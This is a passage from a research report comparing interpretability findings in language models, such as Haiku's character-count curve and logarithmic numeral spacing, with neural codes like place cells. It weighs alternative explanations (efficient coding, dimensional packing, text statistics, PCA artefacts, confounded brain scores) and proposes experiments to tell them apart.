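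Widening alone is therefore weak evidence that the model and the brain share a code. Almost any system that builds up a count from imperfect estimates would show some widening, so it is nearly as likely if the codes differ. The efficient-coding explanation for numerals may also not apply to character counts. Small numerals are common in text because people mention them more often. But every line that reaches 100 characters has also passed through 25, so Haiku meets a count of 25 more often only if some lines end in between, and nobody has measured how many do in its training data.

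## Why unrelated systems can arrive at the same geometry

Two systems with no mechanism in common can still represent a quantity in the same way because they solve the same problem or learn from data with the same structure. They may also look alike because researchers analyse both with a tool that produces the resemblance. Only this last explanation would make the resemblance worthless as evidence, but none of the three requires a model to work like a brain.

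### Giving common values more room

Efficient coding starts from a system with a limited range, such as a neuron that can't fire faster than some maximum rate. Suppose that a quantity s occurs with probability density p(s), and that the system's response f(s) rises from 0 to 1, with a small amount of noise that is the same everywhere. The response carries the most information about s if the system uses all parts of its range equally often. The density of responses is p(s)/f′(s), where f′ is the slope of f, and it is constant if

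f′(s) = p(s).

The response should therefore rise most steeply where values are most common. A change of δ in the quantity moves the response by about f′(s)δ. If the system notices a change only when the response moves by some fixed amount c, the smallest noticeable change is

δ(s) = c / p(s).

When p(s) is proportional to 1/s, this threshold is proportional to s, which is Weber's law. The response f is the integral of p, so f is logarithmic in s.

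In 1981 Simon Laughlin measured how often different contrasts occur in natural scenes and compared the result with the responses of cells in the fly's visual system. The response curve closely followed the cumulative distribution of contrasts, as the formula requires. In 2014 Deep Ganguli and Eero Simoncelli extended the theory to populations of neurons with a limited number of cells and spikes. Such a population carries the most information when it has more cells for common values, and wider tuning curves where the cells are sparse. Thresholds are again proportional to 1/p(s).

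The result depends on what the system optimises, though. If the same population minimises its average squared error instead, thresholds grow only as p(s) to the power −1/4, and a 1/s distribution no longer produces Weber's law. Training a language model reduces errors in predicting the next token and optimises neither objective directly, so precision about a number matters only as far as it improves those predictions.

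Cacioli found that the frequency of whole numbers in web text falls as n to the power −0.773 and regarded this as close enough to 1/n. Cacioli says any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 leads to roughly logarithmic compression. Cacioli doesn't work out the effect of each exponent, but it follows from the formula. If frequency falls as s to the power −α, thresholds grow by a factor of 10 to the power α with every tenfold increase in s. The scale is a power law with exponent 1 − α, except when α is exactly 1.

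| α | Growth of thresholds per tenfold increase | Gap from 10 to 100, relative to 1 to 10 | Gap from 100 to 1,000, relative to 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.773 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

The range from 0.5 to 1.5 is therefore too wide. It includes a square-root scale at one end and, at the other, a scale on which the numbers from 100 to 1,000 take up a tenth as much room as those from 1 to 10. Given the measured exponent, thresholds should grow by a factor of about 5.9 rather than 10, and the scale should be a power law with an exponent of about 0.23. Cacioli's fits to the models' activations instead gave an exponent of about 0.01, which makes the three gaps almost equal.

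So the models compress numerals more than the theory predicts from these frequencies. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the model spaces numbers only by how common they are. It doesn't refute efficient coding, because several steps between the frequencies and the fitted exponent are uncertain. The web text is only a stand-in for the training data. Also, nearly all the larger numbers in the test were round, and round numbers are more common than their neighbours, so a smooth curve through all whole numbers may not describe their frequencies well.

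The fitting method could also be responsible. Cacioli estimated the exponent from the distances between all pairs of numbers, including pairs as far apart as 1 and 1,000. If the numbers lie on a curve, the straight-line distance between far-apart points stops growing, so it underestimates large gaps more than small ones. This would make the gaps in the table look more equal than they are and push the fitted exponent towards zero.

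Cacioli interprets the results as a sign that the statistics of text may be enough to produce a logarithmic geometry without the brain's biological limits. But the derivation requires some limit, because a system with unlimited capacity wouldn't need to give rare values less room. Transformers are limited because they rescale their activations, which keeps vectors from growing without bound, and because a number shares its dimensions with everything else the model represents. Cacioli mentions the shared dimensions as a possible reason for the strong compression.

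*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) examines how GPT-2 small represents the years of the twentieth century. The years lie in almost perfect order along a curve, with recent years further apart. Their spacing fits the logarithm of 2019 − year, where 2019 is the model's release year, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, neighbouring years around 1999 are about six times as far apart as those around 1900. Efficient coding would explain this if people write less often about years longer ago. However, the researchers chose the logarithm after even spacing had fitted badly, and they didn't measure how often each year occurs in text.

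The theory doesn't always predict compression. If character counts turned out to be about equally common in the training data, it would predict that they are evenly spaced, as they nearly are in Llama-3.1-8B. The same theory would then explain why numerals and character counts are spaced differently, which would be better evidence for a shared pressure than another logarithmic scale.

### Packing many values into few dimensions

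Efficient coding concerns how much room each value gets. A separate limit, on the number of dimensions, can explain why the character-count curve twists and why distant counts can have similar vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with n points on a circle. Ideally, each point's vector would be similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all others. If the similarity f depends only on the number of steps between two points, one can write the similarities as a matrix whose entry for points j and k is f(j − k). The eigenvectors of this matrix, the patterns that it rescales without otherwise changing them, are waves:

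Σₖ f(j − k) cos(2πmk/n) = λₘ cos(2πmj/n),

λₘ = Σ_d f(d) cos(2πmd/n).

We can see why by writing k as j − d and expanding the cosine. The sine terms cancel because f is the same in both directions round the circle. The same holds for sine waves, so every whole number m with 0 < m < n/2 gives a cosine wave and a sine wave that each complete m cycles round the circle.

The n points need up to n dimensions for these exact similarities. With only five available, the best approximation in the least-squares sense keeps the five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For a narrow peak, these are the constant pattern and the pairs with m = 1 and m = 2. If the peak is so narrow that their eigenvalues are nearly equal, the similarity between points at an angle θ becomes

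(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

On a circle of 150 points, this similarity falls from 1 to 0 at 30 steps and reaches −0.25 at about 44. It returns to 0 at 60 steps and rises to 0.2 at 75, on the opposite side. The original similarities had no negative values and no second peak. Both appear because the fast waves that would have cancelled the slow ones are missing. The researchers found this ringing in Haiku, and in three dimensions the same curve looks rippled.

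They also obtained ripples without any eigenvectors. In a simulation, they placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, with two rings in the similarity matrix. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball and resembled the curves for colours, dates and years in the work of Modell and colleagues. The simulation contains no text and no neurons, so ripples can't be a sign of either. But it assumes the attraction and repulsion, and it doesn't show that training a language model has the same effect.

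Two observations in Haiku fit the packing account. The ringing gets stronger as the count sharpens from layer 0 to layer 3, as the toy model predicts. The number of characters remaining, which has a smaller range than the count, needs only about two dimensions instead of six. Similar ringing occurs for the row and column numbers of tables, and an earlier study by Adam Yedidia found it in GPT-2's vectors for token positions.

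Packing doesn't fully explain the curve. The boundary heads rely on a linear map that slides the curve along itself. A curve built from waves always allows such a map, because one step round the circle rotates each pair of waves by a fixed angle. The curves from the particle simulation generally don't, so something besides packing must favour waves, possibly the need to compare the count with the line width.

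Modell and colleagues suggest a more general reason for such bending. Later layers mostly start by taking dot products with the residual stream. If a model stores a value z on a simple arc, a dot product can recover z but little else. If it stores coordinates proportional to 1, z, z² and z³, a dot product can compute any cubic function of z. A curve that bends through more dimensions therefore lets later layers compute more functions of z in one step.

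Their theory also explains how a curve can bend without losing the spacing of the values. Suppose the cosine similarity between the unit vectors for two nearby values is a smooth function g of d², the squared distance between the values. The squared distance between the vectors is two minus twice their cosine similarity, which is about −2g′(0)d² for small d. Each short step along the curve is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the step between the values. Adding up these steps makes distance along the curve proportional to distance between the values, though straight-line distance may not be. For dates in an OpenAI embedding model, distance along the curve matched the calendar with a correlation of 0.97, although cosine similarity stopped tracking the calendar over long distances.

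So "the same geometry" can mean that a model and a brain have similar spacing for a quantity or that their curves have similar shapes, and either could be true without the other.

### Curves that come from the text

The toy model assumes that similarity depends on distance. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption holds for some words in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how many months apart they are, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December.

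They start with word embeddings, which are simple models that learn one vector per word from how often words occur together. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities, such models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries close to

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

For the months, each entry in this matrix depends only on the distance between two months round a circle, so the eigenvectors are again waves. The slowest pair of waves places the months on a loop, and the faster ones add ripples. For quantities with two ends, such as historical years, the derivation gives similar waves with different frequencies. The predicted curves match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

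When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, the loop survived in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the time of year, which also affects how often many other words occur. "Snow", for example, could connect December and January even if no sentence names both. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the training data and predicted what would happen.

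In October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They counted which of the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales. Shifting all the chords up or down, or systematically exchanging major and minor, changes these counts little. From this symmetry they predicted that the chords would lie on two interleaved circles, one for major and one for minor, and the predicted positions matched the learned ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Rotating the sky leaves the statistics of stars and other celestial objects roughly unchanged, so for these the theory predicts the three-dimensional equivalent of waves on a circle. They found this pattern in five of the seven language models they examined, and a weaker version in word embeddings trained on four astronomy books.

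The theory predicts different shapes for months, chords and stars, so these results support something more specific than the general claim that smooth data give smooth curves. They also show that the shapes can arise in a very simple system. A word embedding has no layers, attention heads or anything resembling a brain circuit, but it arranges the months much as a large language model does.

The theory could offer another explanation for the logarithmic spacing of numerals. If 100 and 200 occur together, relative to chance, about as often as 10 and 20 do, the text is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, regardless of how frequent each number is. Cacioli's corpus analysis counted single numbers, not pairs, so it can't distinguish this explanation from efficient coding.

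The character count is a harder case. A model can learn a vector for "January" from the words around it, but a count of 42 characters isn't a word, so Haiku has to compute it from token lengths. The researchers mention curves like Haiku's as motivation for their theory, but the theorem about word pairs doesn't apply directly to those curves.

### Curves that come from the analysis

Most pictures of these curves come from principal component analysis, which finds the eigenvectors of a matrix of similarities. So the argument about waves applies to the analysis as well as the model. In *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn showed that the method can produce oscillating components from data that contain no oscillation. Smooth variation over time or space is enough to produce them, because it makes nearby points more alike than distant ones.

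Geneticists had met this problem before, when they plotted principal components of human genetic variation on a map and saw wave-like patterns. Some researchers interpreted these as traces of ancient migrations. In 2008 John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that such waves appear whenever genetic similarity declines with distance, even without any particular migration.

A random walk makes a useful comparison for the character count. Imagine a point that takes 150 random steps in a space with thousands of dimensions. Its path has no helix or other regular shape. Yet its principal components are close to cosines with a half, one, one and a half and more cycles over the whole path, and the share of variance in component k is approximately

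6 / (π²k²).

The first three components of a random walk capture about 83 per cent of the variance, and the first six about 91 per cent. A smoother path would need fewer components to capture the same share. The finding that six directions capture 95 per cent of the variance among Haiku's averages is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The waves also stretch to fit whatever range the researcher analyses, which may be why the length of a turn in Llama's helix seems to depend on the range of counts.

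The artefact can't account for all of the evidence, though. The ringing in Haiku also appears in the cosine similarities between full vectors, before they are reduced to a few components. In a random walk, even after subtracting the average position, the expected similarity between two points may become negative as they get further apart, but it doesn't become positive again, whereas in Haiku it does. An artefact of plotting also couldn't explain why deleting the count's subspace impairs line breaking. The helix for numerals is less open to this objection in one respect, because its periods come from decimal notation.

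Neuroscientists also use principal component analysis on recordings from large groups of neurons. If a brain and a model both represent a quantity smoothly, their principal components will probably look alike whether or not they have anything else in common. Similar plots of these components therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for almost any hypothesis about a shared code or mechanism. Comparing distances in the full space, or predicting the wavelength in advance, would be more informative.

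### Convergence across models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as artificial neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text.

To test this, the researchers gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then measured how far the two kinds of model agreed about which items are most similar. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, which supports the claimed trend. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

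"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues, much as Karkada and colleagues do, that certain learning methods lead a network to represent how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. Colours that are close together in images also tend to occur in similar contexts in text, so a vision model and a language model can arrange them alike without sharing any parts.

A 2026 test by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić supports a weaker version of the claim. They found that common measures of similarity tend to rise with network size, so larger models can appear to converge when they don't. To correct for this, they compared each score with the score the same measure gives when the items are mismatched. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items then disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

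The remaining similarity is too coarse to support the comparison with place cells or number neurons. Two systems can both represent 41 as close to 42 and still have different tuning curves, spacing and ringing. Language models also learn from overlapping collections of web text, so, a little like related species, they aren't independent cases. Similarities between them are therefore weaker evidence of convergence than they seem.

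### What a common cause can tell us

We can interpret these resemblances in two ways. One is that they are informative because the systems are unrelated. If a brain and a transformer have both found the best solution to a problem, we can learn something about the problem from their agreement. The other is that causes this general could produce the same geometry in almost any system, so the resemblance is not evidence of how either one works.

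These views conflict less than they appear to, because the first concerns a shared pressure and the second a shared mechanism. For example, the combined activity patterns of the grid cells in one module form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) derive this shape from path integration. Adding up movements gives the same result in any order, and firing rates are limited. Under these and some further assumptions, the activity must lie on a torus.

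The same researchers show that a different requirement, preserving the distances of a flat space without edges, also leads to a torus. The torus is therefore good evidence that one of these requirements, or something similar, shapes the code, but it doesn't show which one. It also doesn't determine how individual cells behave. When Xu and colleagues built a torus into a simple network, hexagonal fields appeared only when the torus was intermediate in size. A smaller torus produced diffuse fields, and a larger one produced fields arranged more like a square grid.

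The shape of the count representation is even less distinctive. Any continuous code that gives each count its own vector will form a curve with two ends, as will the height of the mercury in a thermometer. Finding such a curve in both Haiku and a rat's hippocampus is evidence only that they represent the same kind of variable. The spacing and the ringing could be more informative, because they depend on how common the values are and how many dimensions the system can use.

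Anyone who explains a resemblance by a shared pressure also has to show that both systems are under it. There is fairly good evidence that the statistics of text and a shortage of dimensions affect the geometry in language models. A shortage of dimensions is less plausible for place cells. Haiku packs 150 counts into about six directions, whereas a rat's hippocampus has hundreds of thousands of cells, most of them silent at any one place. Firing rates also can't be negative, so the patterns for two distant places can be unrelated but not opposite. In Haiku, the vectors for some pairs of counts are partly opposite. The packing account therefore predicts a difference between the model and the brain here. Gurnee and colleagues called parts of the representation unique to the residual stream, and ringing is probably one of the features they meant.

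## What neuroscience and interpretability could test together

If the packing account is right, ringing should appear in Haiku but not in a rat's hippocampus. Testing this would require measuring both systems in the same way, but Gurnee and colleagues measured only the model and relied on published papers for the biology. They cite three proposals for collaboration between neuroscience and interpretability. These and other proposals differ in what each field is supposed to gain.

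### What each field could offer the other

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers are repeating mistakes neuroscientists have already made. One mistake is to find a component that affects the output and call it the mechanism. For example, researchers had located factual knowledge in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but changing those layers didn't edit the facts as reliably as expected.

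Vilas and colleagues want researchers to describe a mechanism at four levels, which are Marr's three with the middle one split into an algorithm and its basic operations. Suppose a model has to name the capital of France. At the top level, it fills in the missing part of a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an attribute. The algorithm might boost everything associated with France and everything associated with capitals, then pick an answer that got both boosts. The basic operation might be a lookup, in which one vector detects a pattern and a paired vector adds the associated information. At the bottom level, MLP or attention layers could implement the lookup.

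The account of line breaking in Haiku meets this standard quite well. It describes the task, the steps, the rotation that compares two counts, and the attention heads that perform it. The comparison with place cells is only about how the count is represented.

Vilas and colleagues also ask for severe tests, which are likely to expose a false hypothesis. They think a prediction about a trained model should, at a minimum, differ from the prediction for an untrained one. Researchers should also check whether the mechanism stays the same in larger models and in models trained from other random starting points.

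Zhonghao He and co-authors, including Gurnee, made a more symmetrical proposal the same year. They sort analytical tools by Marr's levels so that researchers can apply the same tools to brains and artificial networks. In *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*, Leshinskaya and Webb look to psychology instead. Speakers at their 2025 symposium compared models with findings about human thought rather than with neurons. Jiahai Feng, for instance, studied how a model given text about Laura the physicist and Greg the nurse tracks who has which job. He used interventions to confirm that the model marks each name and the matching job with an abstract vector. Idan Blank found that even attention heads specialized for grammatical relations respond to whether a sentence is plausible, much as people do when they process language. Similarities like this could hold even if nothing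 in the model resembled a neuron.

In *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Grace Lindsay and David Bau propose applying the analysis methods of neuroscience to artificial networks to find out how good the methods are. Researchers can inspect every connection in an artificial network, so they can check the conclusions a method leads them to. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes one such check. Lindsay's team found units in an image network that were active only for certain objects. When the researchers traced the flow of information, they found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognize things.

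Some proposals would make models more like brains. *Lost in Translation* (2024) suggests borrowing properties such as sparsity and modularity. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* favours tuning models on brain data and then perturbing them, though this takes more data than a single study usually provides. Such models might be useful, but they would be poor evidence of convergence. If engineers build in sparse activity because brains have it, they learn nothing new by finding it in the model afterwards. The networks trained on simulated place cells had a similar problem.

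### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran the kind of check that Lindsay and Bau recommend, on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early Apple and Atari machines, down to its 3,510 transistors. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours and applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip.

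Removing the transistors one at a time had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The other 385 removals affected only some of the games, and some of these transistors were necessary for just one. A neuroscientist who interpreted this pattern as they would in an animal might conclude that some transistors were specialized for Donkey Kong. But each transistor does something far more basic, such as part of an addition, that only some of the games need.

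Jonas and Kording also plotted tuning curves for transistors and found some whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although these transistors have no direct role in setting brightness. So even if a transistor, feature or neuron has a clear tuning curve for some quantity, that doesn't show that its function is to represent that quantity.

The ablation experiment in Haiku is worryingly similar to the removal of transistors, since it damaged line-break predictions and spared the others. The patching experiment is less vulnerable to this kind of mistake. When the researchers inserted a different count, the model decided whether to break the line based on that count, which would be hard to explain if the directions were just a general resource that line breaking needs.

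One objection to the study is that a microprocessor is a poor model of a brain. Its designers meant it to run any program, so there is no reason for a transistor to specialize in one game. Evolution and learning, however, can fit neurons to particular tasks, and training can do the same for parts of a language model. The study's methods also had some success. One that reduces the activity to a few components found signals related to the processor's clock and to reading and writing memory, though the researchers could recognize them only because they already knew the design.

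### What scores for predicting brain activity measure

Much existing work comparing language models with brains uses a brain score. Researchers record brain activity while people read or listen, give the same text to a model, and fit a linear map from the model's activations to the recordings. They then test how well the map predicts recordings they set aside. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way and reported that the best ones predicted nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variance (the part of the signal that isn't noise) in responses to sentences. Some untrained models also scored well, which suggested that the transformer architecture itself might be brain-like.

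Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed three of the data sets in 2024. In the one they examined most closely, people had read short passages in a scanner, and earlier researchers had set aside individual sentences at random. Brain signals change slowly, so the response to a sentence resembles the responses to its neighbours. If a passage has four sentences and a fifth of all sentences are set aside, the probability that at least one of a test sentence's three companions was used to fit the map is about

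1 − 0.2³ ≈ 0.99.

With this method, a feature that encoded only which sentences were close together in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. When the researchers kept neighbouring sentences together, untrained models explained nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage explained. For trained models, length, position and fixed word vectors accounted for most of the score, and context and sentence structure added only a little.

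In 2025 Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to more models, methods and data sets. Simple variables such as position and how fast people encountered words did about as well as trained models and fully accounted for the scores of untrained models.

A fairer measure is what the model adds to these variables:

R²(simple variables and model) − R²(simple variables).

Suppose the simple variables explain 10 per cent of the variance, the model 11 per cent, and both together 12 per cent. The model then adds 2 percentage points to what the simple variables explain, although it explains 11 per cent on its own.

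Two studies partly answer this criticism. In work described by The Transmitter, two students of the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko altered the sentences given to a model and checked how well it still matched people's brain responses to the originals. Dropping small words made little difference. Swapping a noun and a verb, as in "the quick brown jump foxed", made the match much worse, even though it leaves the sentence's length and position unchanged. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training and found that their scores rose mainly as they learned the formal rules of language. Untrained models already contain information about length and position, so these variables can't easily explain the rise. The claim that the scores reflect only simple confounds is therefore too strong, but a high score is still weak evidence of a shared mechanism until researchers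 subtract the confounds' effects.

Average scores can also hide systematic failures. Fedorenko and her student Eghbal Hosseini looked for sentences that different models represent differently, and no model matched the human responses to them. The models matched human responses only to sentences that they all represented alike. Testing models on sentences they represent differently is more severe than averaging over ordinary text.

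The comparison between Haiku and place cells doesn't use brain scores. But trying to strengthen it by predicting hippocampal recordings from Haiku's activations would have the same problem, because almost any quantity that increases along a line of text will predict one that increases along a track.

### Joint work so far

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a localizer, a short test that compares brain responses to sentences with responses to, for example, lists of made-up words. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, applied localizers to 18 language models (*New preprint*, 2025). They found units that mirror the brain's networks for language, for thinking about other minds, and for demanding tasks in general. Removing the language units badly damaged the models' language abilities, while removing random units did not. The evidence for the other two networks varied considerably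 between models. Unlike the selective units that Lindsay's team examined, these language units matter for what the model does, but this doesn't show that they work the way the brain's language areas do.

Other researchers combine interventions with brain scores. Sagimbayeva and Dong (2025), in *Encoding Brain Regions with Sentiment-Relevant Circuits in LLMs*, removed attention heads that a model uses to process sentiment and found that the model's activations then predicted activity in the brain's language regions less well. This result is more specific than a score for a whole layer, but it doesn't show that the brain processes sentiment in the same way, since the heads could also carry other information that predicts the recordings.

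Researchers have begun to use sparse dictionaries to study both artificial networks and brains. In 2023 David Klindt, Sophia Sanborn and colleagues looked for directions in the activity of image networks that were easier to interpret than single units, then applied the same approach to recordings of visual responses in brains. Their conclusions largely carried over, which suggests that brains might use superposition too. In 2025 Laurence Freeman and colleagues added a sparse autoencoder to a transformer that infers what a mouse is seeing from recordings of its visual cortex. Some of the features responded selectively to properties such as orientation, but they describe the transformer's activations, and so describe the mouse's neurons only indirectly. Other researchers have split the activations of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B into sparse features to see which predict people's brain responses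 to language. Features related to meaning reached 94 per cent of the best score, but that score was a correlation of only about 0.3.

*Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start from a match between a model and a brain and look for the parts of the model responsible, as Sagimbayeva and Dong did, or start from a mechanism in a model and look for it in the brain. Katharina Dobs's research on vision comes close to the second approach. The Transmitter reports that her team trained a network to recognize objects and faces, and it developed separate units for each. The team then tried food as a control, expecting no separation because nobody had found a food area in the visual cortex. The network separated food as well, and other teams later found food areas in the human visual cortex. Because the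 network's result came first, nobody could have chosen it to match the brain findings.

### A comparison that starts from a theory

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, starts from global workspace theory, whereas the researchers in the line-breaking study found features first and then noticed that they resembled place cells. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a theory of the brain. In this account, many specialized processes work in parallel, and a workspace with limited capacity makes a few selected contents available to all of them.

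The theory predicts that the contents of the workspace are available for report and reasoning, that most other processing stays outside it, and that content enters it abruptly rather than gradually, which in the brain is called ignition. The researchers found counterparts of all three in the middle layers of their models. They reported that they didn't find the separate, encapsulated input processors that one might also expect.

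Starting from a theory gives researchers less freedom to choose a comparison that favors a match, and it makes mismatches easier to notice. They still have to decide what counts as ignition in a transformer. Their main example is the sharp switch between two countries when they blended the countries' vectors. A network that has to settle on one of two answers may switch sharply even without a workspace, so this test needs a control. In Dehaene's account, ignition also depends on feedback that sustains activity, whereas a transformer's layers pass information forward only once for each token. The match is therefore better evidence for a similar functional organization than for the same mechanism.

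The five tests below apply similar rigor to the place-cell and number comparisons and to the perceptual label. All five are this report's suggestions, not published proposals, though some of their controls come from the work above.

### Equally common line positions

Wider fields could result from efficient coding, which gives rarer values wider fields, or from errors that accumulate as the model counts. Training small transformers on the same prose wrapped in two ways can separate these explanations. In one version, line widths are spread evenly between 15 and 150 characters, so about 93 per cent of lines are wide enough to reach position 25, but only 37 per cent to reach position 100. In the other version, every line is 150 characters wide, so nearly all positions are equally common.

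This isn't quite enough, because in the second version only counts near 150 help to predict a line break, so training does little to make the model precise about the others. To make every count useful, one could insert a marker at random places, followed by one of 150 symbols that stand for the current count. The count would exclude the marker and symbol.

| Training text | Width of the field at 100 relative to 25, efficient coding | Same ratio, independent accumulated errors |
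|---|---|---|
| Line widths from 15 to 150 | 2.5 | Up to 2 |
| All lines 150 wide | 1 | Up to 2 |

The first column of predictions assumes that the model maximizes information, so widths are proportional to 1/p(s). The contrast between the rows matters more than the exact values. The widening should disappear in the second version if it comes from efficient coding, but stay if it comes from accumulated error.

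A further variation would use tokens of exactly one character. This would eliminate errors in estimating token length, so much of the accumulated error should disappear. If the fields still widened when all positions were equally common, attention itself might be the cause. A head that attends equally to a line break and the j tokens after it gives the break a weight of 1/(j + 1). This weight changes about 15 times less between tokens 100 and 101 than between tokens 25 and 26, so later counts are harder to tell apart.

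This test needs little compute and no animals. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which predicting line breaks was among the 400 most prominent skills of a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters. Researchers should train several models on each version and measure the widths with probes, so that a dictionary can't affect the measurements. The result might not carry over to much larger models, which are trained on many kinds of text.

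### A change of document format

Place cells may remap when an animal enters a different room, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is a different kind of document. Researchers could measure the tuning curves of position features in prose, source code, quoted emails and git diffs, selecting the features separately for each format. They could also train a probe for character count on prose and apply it to the other formats. Both tests matter because a dictionary can assign different features to the same underlying representation.

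| Position features in the new format | Probe trained on prose | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same features, same strength | Works | No remapping |
| Same features, different strength | Works | Similar to rate remapping |
| Different features | Works | The dictionary splits one representation by format |
| Different features | Fails, but a new probe works | Similar to global remapping |

If the model has a code like that of place cells, the last row should apply at least when the formats are very different. If it only needs a count, it could reuse the same one everywhere. Git diffs are a special case, because the fields' preferred distances might stay the same but run from "@@" instead of the line break. This would be a change of reference frame, like the one in rats when the experimenters moved the box.

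Global remapping would be better evidence for the place-cell comparison than overlapping fields are, since few people would expect it from a simple counter. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a model might learn separate counters for code and prose for reasons unrelated to navigation. The small number of features is also a practical problem, since with ten of them the rank correlation between preferred positions in two formats must exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The test would take Anthropic little time on Haiku, and others could run it on open models with public dictionaries, such as Llama-3.1-8B.

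### One analysis for rats and models

Researchers could compare the codes directly by running the same analysis on hippocampal recordings from a track and a language model's activations along a line of text. They would divide the track and the line into the same number of positions, use the same number of recorded elements from each, and add noise to the model's activations to match the recordings. They would then compare how the fields widen and how similarity between positions changes with distance.

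The controls matter as much as the comparison. Testing an untrained model would show how much of the resemblance comes from the architecture. Shifting the spikes in time relative to the animal's movements would break the link with position, as would pairing the model's activations with counts from other lines. Running the analysis on smooth artificial data would show what it finds without a brain or a language model. Cacioli used controls of this kind for numerals, including a shuffled test and 26 nouns matched to the numbers in frequency.

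Suppose that s(R, M) is the similarity between a rat and the trained model on some measure, s(R, C) the similarity between a rat and the best control, and s(R, R′) the similarity between two rats. A useful score is

[s(R, M) − s(R, C)] / [s(R, R′) − s(R, C)].

The score is 0 if the model is no more similar to a rat than the control is, and 1 if it is as similar as another rat is. If the similarity to a rat were 0.80 for the model, 0.75 for the control and 0.90 for another rat, the model would score only 0.33, even though 0.80 sounds high.

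If the brain and the model share a code, the score should be well above 0 on several measures, whereas it should be close to 0 if smoothness alone explains the resemblance. The packing account predicts ringing and negative similarities only in the model. Researchers could also train a sparse dictionary on the recordings and on the artificial data to see how much of the neatness of the fields comes from the dictionary.

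Laboratories have already published suitable recordings, so the work would probably take months and require no new animals. The hard part is deciding how to match such different data, which researchers should do before they see any results. Recordings from tracks of varying length would be best, because researchers can use them to tell whether a cell's activity depends on distance from the start or distance to the end.

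### Patching the count and stimulating place cells

Robinson and colleagues added activity to a few of a mouse's place cells while the cells for its actual location could keep firing, whereas the patching in Haiku replaced the whole count. Adding one or two position features to the activations without removing anything would match the mouse experiment more closely.

Suppose that the rest of the system estimates position as an average of the preferred positions xᵢ, weighted by the activities rᵢ:

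Σ rᵢxᵢ / Σ rᵢ.

A researcher could take two elements that prefer position 25, each active at a strength of 1, and add one that prefers position 100 at the same strength. If the system averages the preferred positions, weighted by activity, the estimate is (25 + 25 + 100)/3 = 50. If it follows the most active element, the estimate should stay at 25 until the added element becomes the most active, then jump to 100. The features may instead only describe parts of a curve. In that case, adding one need not have an effect related to position 100, although patching the whole count would still work.

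In the first two cases, individual features would behave as elements of a place-like code, and comparing the model's response with that of mice would show whether both systems combine the elements in the same way. The published mouse experiment can't show this, because licking at a reward site doesn't distinguish an intermediate estimate from a jump. The model experiment would take days, but the mouse experiment would require mice trained to do different things at several locations, and only a few laboratories can stimulate chosen cells precisely enough.

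Chris Olah, a co-author of the line-breaking study, notes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that researchers can edit an artificial network more finely than they can control a brain's neurons with light (optogenetics). But later layers of the network can counteract an edit. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to unusual points and followed them through the next layers. After changes in early layers, the activations drifted back towards their original positions, though the researchers call this result preliminary. If an intervention seems to fail, later layers may have corrected it, so researchers should measure the count again a few layers after changing it. In mice, other cells can respond to the stimulation, which complicates results in a similar way.

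### An instruction to ignore "@@"

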